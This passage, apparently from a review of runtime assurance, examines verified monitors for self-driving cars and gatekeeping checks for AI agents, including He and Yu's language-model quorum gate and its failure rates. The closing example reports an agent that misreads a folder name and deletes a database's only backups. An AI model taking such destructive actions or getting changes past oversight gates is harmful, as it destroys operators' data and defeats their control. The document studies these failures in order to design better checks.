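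Bansal and colleagues prove exactly when this algorithm detects an upright obstacle on flat ground. A beam that points down at an angle ξ from a sensor at height H reaches the distance D at a height of

```
H − D · tan ξ
```

For example, a sensor 2.184 metres above the ground might send beams at 3.3, 3.0 and 2.7 degrees below horizontal towards an obstacle 40 metres away. The first beam hits the ground at 37.9 metres. The other two reach the obstacle's distance at heights of 9 and 30 centimetres. An obstacle at least 30 centimetres tall intercepts both, which guarantees detection. A box 20 centimetres tall intercepts only the lower one. The slope from the first beam's ground point to the point where the second beam hits the box is about 2.4 degrees, so the algorithm classifies the box as road.

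Such a limit determines a maximum safe speed. If every relevant obstacle is at least 30 centimetres tall, and the car reacts within half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it can stop within 40 metres from speeds of up to 17.7 metres per second.

The guarantee requires that the obstacle be wide enough for a beam to hit it (just under 18 centimetres at a distance of 75 metres), that there be a LiDAR point on the ground in front of it, and that each beam return from the first solid object it meets. By the researchers' rule of thumb, haze cuts the sensor's range to a tenth, from 75 metres to 7.5 metres, and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth, or 75 centimetres. The safe speed in haze would be about 6.5 metres per second. Bansal and colleagues leave detecting haze and fog to other methods, so the verified detector needs another monitor to determine when its theorem applies.

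### Two-way communication in Synergistic Simplex

Perception Simplex can only stop the car, and it does so even for obstacles that are merely nearby. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to reduce these needless stops by letting the two layers exchange information.

In one direction, the verified layer sends the neural network's planner the limits that a proposed action would break, such as the position of a missed obstacle. The planner may then propose another action. If that also fails the check, the car brakes. This feedback cannot weaken the guarantee, because the verified layer checks every action before the car carries it out.

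The other direction is riskier, because the verified layer uses the neural network's estimate of the lane boundaries. The verified layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away. Bansal and colleagues prove that the car remains protected against missed obstacles as long as the lane estimate is correct. They forbid the verified layer from using any output on which the neural obstacle detector depends, such as the result of an earlier processing step, because one fault there could make both detectors fail.

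If the lane estimate and the neural obstacle detector both fail, Synergistic Simplex is less safe than the older Perception Simplex. An obstacle straight ahead may appear to be in the next lane, in which case the car only releases the accelerator. Suppose the probability is 0.2 that a wrong lane estimate causes an accident by itself, 0.9 that an uncorrected missed obstacle causes one, and 0.5 that a wrong lane estimate misleads the verified layer. The paper's formulas then give an accident risk of 20% with Perception Simplex, 56% with Synergistic Simplex and 92% with the neural network alone. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but it depends on probabilities that they did not measure.

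The lane exchange was tested in the driving simulator CARLA, with ten runs for each design and obstacle position. The tests imitated a missed obstacle by replaying driving commands recorded on an empty road.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes finished, obstacle in lane | Routes finished, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
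| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

No car hit the obstacle in the next lane, so nine of Perception Simplex's stops there were needless. Lane information reduced the needless stops to three. Completed runs still took longer with either Simplex design, at about 15 seconds compared with 10.5 seconds without one.

The driving network in CARLA could not accept external limits, so the researchers tested that exchange separately in another simulator, nuPlan. The car finished 29 of 39 routes there despite an obstacle in its lane, because the planner sometimes changed lanes before braking became necessary. The CARLA tests used only stationary obstacles and clear weather, and the researchers assumed a correct lane estimate, so the tests do not cover the case in which the two-way design is weaker.

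### Faults shared by the monitor and the system

Bansal and colleagues count two functions as independent if neither depends on the other's output, even if both depend on the same source. In the CARLA tests, one neural network computed the lanes and the obstacles from the same camera and LiDAR data, so a single bad input could make both wrong. The verified detector also reads LiDAR data, and the proof assumes that no sensor fails.

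Fallback-safe MPC has a similar weak point, because its emergency plan for the aircraft relies on a correct speed measurement. Heavy rain could block the camera's view and also make the wheels lock. If the aircraft measures speed by counting wheel turns, it would then measure a speed of zero while it slides.

*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos, 2026) points out that an alarm from a *coverage monitor* does not prove what caused it. Such a monitor holds a library of models, each validated for certain conditions, and raises an alarm when none of them explains the current measurements well. On the wet road, a mismatch between braking and speed could come from weak brakes or from a faulty speed sensor. The vehicle should brake earlier in the first case and ignore the sensor's readings in the second.

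The alarm threshold does not guarantee a false-alarm rate, because engineers fit it to past data and conditions change. Separate models may share sensors, preprocessing, hardware, training data and software tools. Detecting a mismatch makes the system safe only if the alarm comes early enough, the system switches to the fallback fast enough, and the fallback can handle the state it inherits. Spotorno and colleagues propose injecting faults that affect several components at once, but they have not yet tested their own design.

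## Proposals for foundation models and AI agents

The supervised components in the earlier cases set a flow, a speed or a thrust. A *foundation model* is a large neural network that developers train on broad data and then use for many tasks. Language models are the best-known kind. An *AI agent* built on such a model can run commands, change settings and send messages. Its environment includes software, organisations and people, and nobody has an equation like x′ = f for these.

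### Guaranteed Safe AI and the Safeguarded AI programme

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that AI systems come with quantitative safety guarantees. In its framework, a world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the water tank, the world model would be the hybrid program α*, the specification would be 0 ≤ x ≤ m, and the verifier would be KeYmaera X.

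The framework is broader than dL. The evidence can be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm, and the framework allows a set of world models, as with the learning agents that keep several proved models.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider testing insufficient because conditions change after the tests. For example, a self-driving car's record of a million miles without intervention may stop being informative once human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. They also expect powerful AI itself to create unprecedented situations.

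A fixed world model has the same problem. The definition therefore requires it to cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that matter to the specification, and to include too much rather than too little where feasible. For the tank, the model would have to include the person with the two-litre bucket. If it leaves that person out, the system doesn't meet the definition, but the verifier will still accept the proof.

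Dalrymple launched a programme to develop this approach at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. The programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), mentions both parts of runtime detection. One checks whether new observations are consistent with the mathematical model of the environment, and would alert people to anomalies as an additional layer of defence. The other, for systems that control physical processes, combines a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, and the certificate covers their joint behaviour. Ammann does not specify how to derive the monitor from the model or when the backup should take over.

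When the programme began in mid-2024, it aimed to show that advanced AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA (2025) reported in an interview that by late 2025 the programme had stopped selecting applicants for its machine-learning strand. Ammann writes that AI progressed faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme moved the £18 million meant for training models to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and its first applications are now in cybersecurity.

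ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple is now its technical adviser, according to the programme page. ARIA reviews applications for further projects quarterly, and the cut-off for the current cycle is 31 October 2026.

### Four designs and their substitutes for a verified model

Four works adopt the principle behind Simplex, that an untrusted component may propose actions but a separate mechanism decides whether to accept them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) is a research agenda for vehicles, drones and robots. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-agent system for engineering work, such as simulating the airflow around an aircraft. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a check that changes to cloud infrastructure must pass before they are made. *ADMITBench*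 (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for the advice that language models give to operators of industrial plants.

| Design | In place of the verified model | What the check observes | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research agenda | A symbolic world model and contracts between components | Objects, relations, uncertainty and the contracts' assumptions | A verified safe controller, for example for emergency braking or hovering |
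| GURU | Explicit rules and limits, plus a validated solver | A proposed action and its predicted effect | Block or demote the action, use a predefined fallback, or ask a human |
| Quorum gate | Declared invariants and the judgement of several language models | A proposed change, the evidence for it and a snapshot of the system | Leave the system unchanged, and reject or escalate the proposal |
| ADMITBench | A plant profile written by engineers | A structured record of the proposed action | None takes over, but "hold", "verify" and "escalate" can be correct answers |

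In the research agenda, neural networks turn camera images into a symbolic world model, such as a list of objects with their positions and movements. Proofs then cover contracts such as "if the position error stays below this bound, the planner keeps a safe distance". If the networks miss a pedestrian, all later reasoning can be wrong about the road even if it follows correctly from the list. The monitor's numerical thresholds come partly from tests, and the researchers state that this calibration does not make them formal guarantees.

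GURU relies on established physics software. Learned components propose actions, a rules engine checks them against limits, and a solver or another validated algorithm makes the final decision. "Validated" is weaker than "verified", since engineers usually validate a solver by comparing its results with measurements. The language model only translates people's requests into records with types and units. If it turned Mach 0.6 into Mach 6, the record could still have a valid type, unit and range. Grosvenor and colleagues acknowledge that a structurally valid record is not complete engineering validation.

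They also tested the system with the symbolic constraints switched off. A measure of how well the simulation grid captures the air next to an aircraft's surface fell from 98% to 85%, averaged over 312 surfaces. The test shows that the constraints improve grids, but it does not measure how often they stop a dangerous action.

ADMITBench separates diagnosis from action. A language model may correctly recognise that a reactor is losing its cooling and still recommend a step that breaks a procedure or relies on a faulty sensor. The evaluator checks the recommendation for completeness, valid evidence, understanding of the hazard, permission to act and physical consequences. Failing any check disqualifies the recommendation, however useful it is otherwise. Misra and colleagues state that the benchmark lacks the formal guarantees of runtime assurance. Each verdict applies to one recommendation under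 one plant profile, and mistakes in that profile can make it misleading.

### What the quorum gate proves

He and Yu's design uses language models the most, because they also do the checking. An agent that wants to change a cloud system submits a contract containing the change and the invariants that must hold afterwards, together with a signed record of its evidence. Two, four or seven language models then examine the proposal, depending on how much damage the change could do. They take different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, and cannot change the system themselves. The gate carries out the change only if the weighted votes reach a threshold and no critical role vetoes it. If the relevant part of the system changes in the meantime, the votes expire.

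He and Yu sketch a proof that no change can bypass this procedure, assuming that every change must go through the gate and that the gate's signing keys are secure. They say that the proof does not make an approved change safe. The procedure ends when the change takes effect, so unlike a model monitor, it does not compare the result with the prediction.

The evidence for the models' judgement comes from synthetic scenarios. The figures below are for cases that He and Yu could label as clearly safe or unsafe.

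| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing agent checks itself | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Several copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Full quorum | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The last result corresponds to about 2 approvals in 600 trials. The comparison with several copies of one model overstates the benefit of diversity, because the copies were all of a compact model, while the full quorum could also use stronger models.

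The quorum depends on its members making different mistakes. When He and Yu resampled the results so that the models' failures were fully correlated, unsafe approvals rose to 8.4%. Language models often share training data, so their errors can have a common cause.

### Can anyone model an agent's surroundings?

The main objection to extending runtime detection to AI agents is that nobody has an adequate model of people, software and institutions from which to derive a transition check. The tank's monitor works because an equation connects the flow to the next water level. But when an agent emails a supplier to cancel an order, the supplier may agree, ignore the message, charge a fee or sue. If the model allows all of these responses, none counts as a departure, and one can prove very little about the outcome. If it allows only agreement, the monitor flags ordinary behaviour as a departure.

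A disturbance bound handles this trade-off for the tank because engineers can estimate the size of an unexpected inflow, but a supplier's possible reactions have no such scale.

The safety specification is also difficult. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is that an AI system should never take an action that may plausibly cause harm to a person. Writing this formally requires definitions of harm and causation, and they acknowledge that neither is easy to formalise in general.

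Supporters of formal methods accept part of the objection. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, building and verifying a faithful model of a complete system with learned components is generally intractable. Ammann suggests that in scientific modelling, where she includes macroeconomics, verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness.

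*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends confining proofs to narrow interfaces that engineers can model well. Developers would prove properties of contracts, data translations and small guard components, and leave the foundation model itself unverified. Any proposal from the foundation model would then take effect only if it passed the checks at the interface. If developers replace the model, they may only need to show that the new one meets the same contracts.

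Ammann cites a software precedent from HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Formally verified components, including a small operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. This supports the claim that proofs about narrow components can hold up in practice, but it is less informative about an agent whose harmful commands are all valid uses of those components.

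### A deleted backup

One of He and Yu's examples can be used to test both positions. An agent receives a storage alert and finds that a backup volume is 95% full. The volume's `/backups/active/` folder contains the database's only usable restore points. The agent misreads "active" as "still in progress" and deletes the folder's contents. The command is syntactically correct, and the agent has permission to run it.

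He and Yu also give a sample contract for a similar clean-up task, with an invariant called "active-restores-exist". The formula only requires that at least one backup volume exists. Deleting every file leaves the volume in place, so the invariant still holds. The sample contract restricts deletion to a different folder, but the proposing agent writes the contract and could name the wrong folder. The language models might detect the mistake, but the formal check would not.

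A better interface model fixes this without any theory of what people mean by "active". Let R be the set of restore points that have passed a test restore, and D the set that a command would delete. The gate could then apply two checks:

```
before the deletion    R without D contains at least one restore point
after the deletion     R⁺  =  R without D
```

The first works like a controller monitor. In the example, D contains all of R, so the gate blocks the command. The second works like a model monitor and raises an alarm if a restore point disappears for any other reason.

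He and Yu's test set gives the reply some support. They labelled its scenarios with deterministic rules about the system's state, the proposed change, the invariants and the evidence, and then reviewed the labels. A program with the same rules and information could therefore have judged nearly all the clear cases without a language model. The fixed rules in the table did badly, but they had only the request and its metadata, so part of the gap between 34.7% and 0.3% may reflect missing information rather than a need for judgement.

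The objection is stronger when the harm depends on something outside the interface. Suppose a court has ordered the company to keep last year's backups. The agent deletes them but leaves yesterday's, so both checks pass. Engineers could add a "keep until" date to each backup, but somebody would have to know about the order and enter the date. The ambiguous scenarios in He and Yu's paper, which the main results exclude, have similar gaps. In one, an agent plans to replace a database password, but the evidence does not show whether the programs that use it are ready for the change.

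Even for restore points, the checks need a margin. If an administrator deletes the last one without going through the gate, the second check detects the deletion only after the data is gone. The gate could instead require at least k + 1 restore points to remain, where k is the largest number that could disappear between checks. Somebody has to justify k, which is a disturbance bound. If all the copies are on one disk, a single failure can remove them all.

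Blocking the deletion is also an incomplete fallback because the volume keeps filling. Suppose it has 50 gigabytes left and new backups take up 10 gigabytes an hour. A person then has five hours to find another solution. At 100 gigabytes an hour, they have only 30 minutes. He and Yu assume that 5% of human reviews take more than 45 minutes, so at least one review in twenty would come too late. The system would then keep its old restore points but be unable to save new ones.
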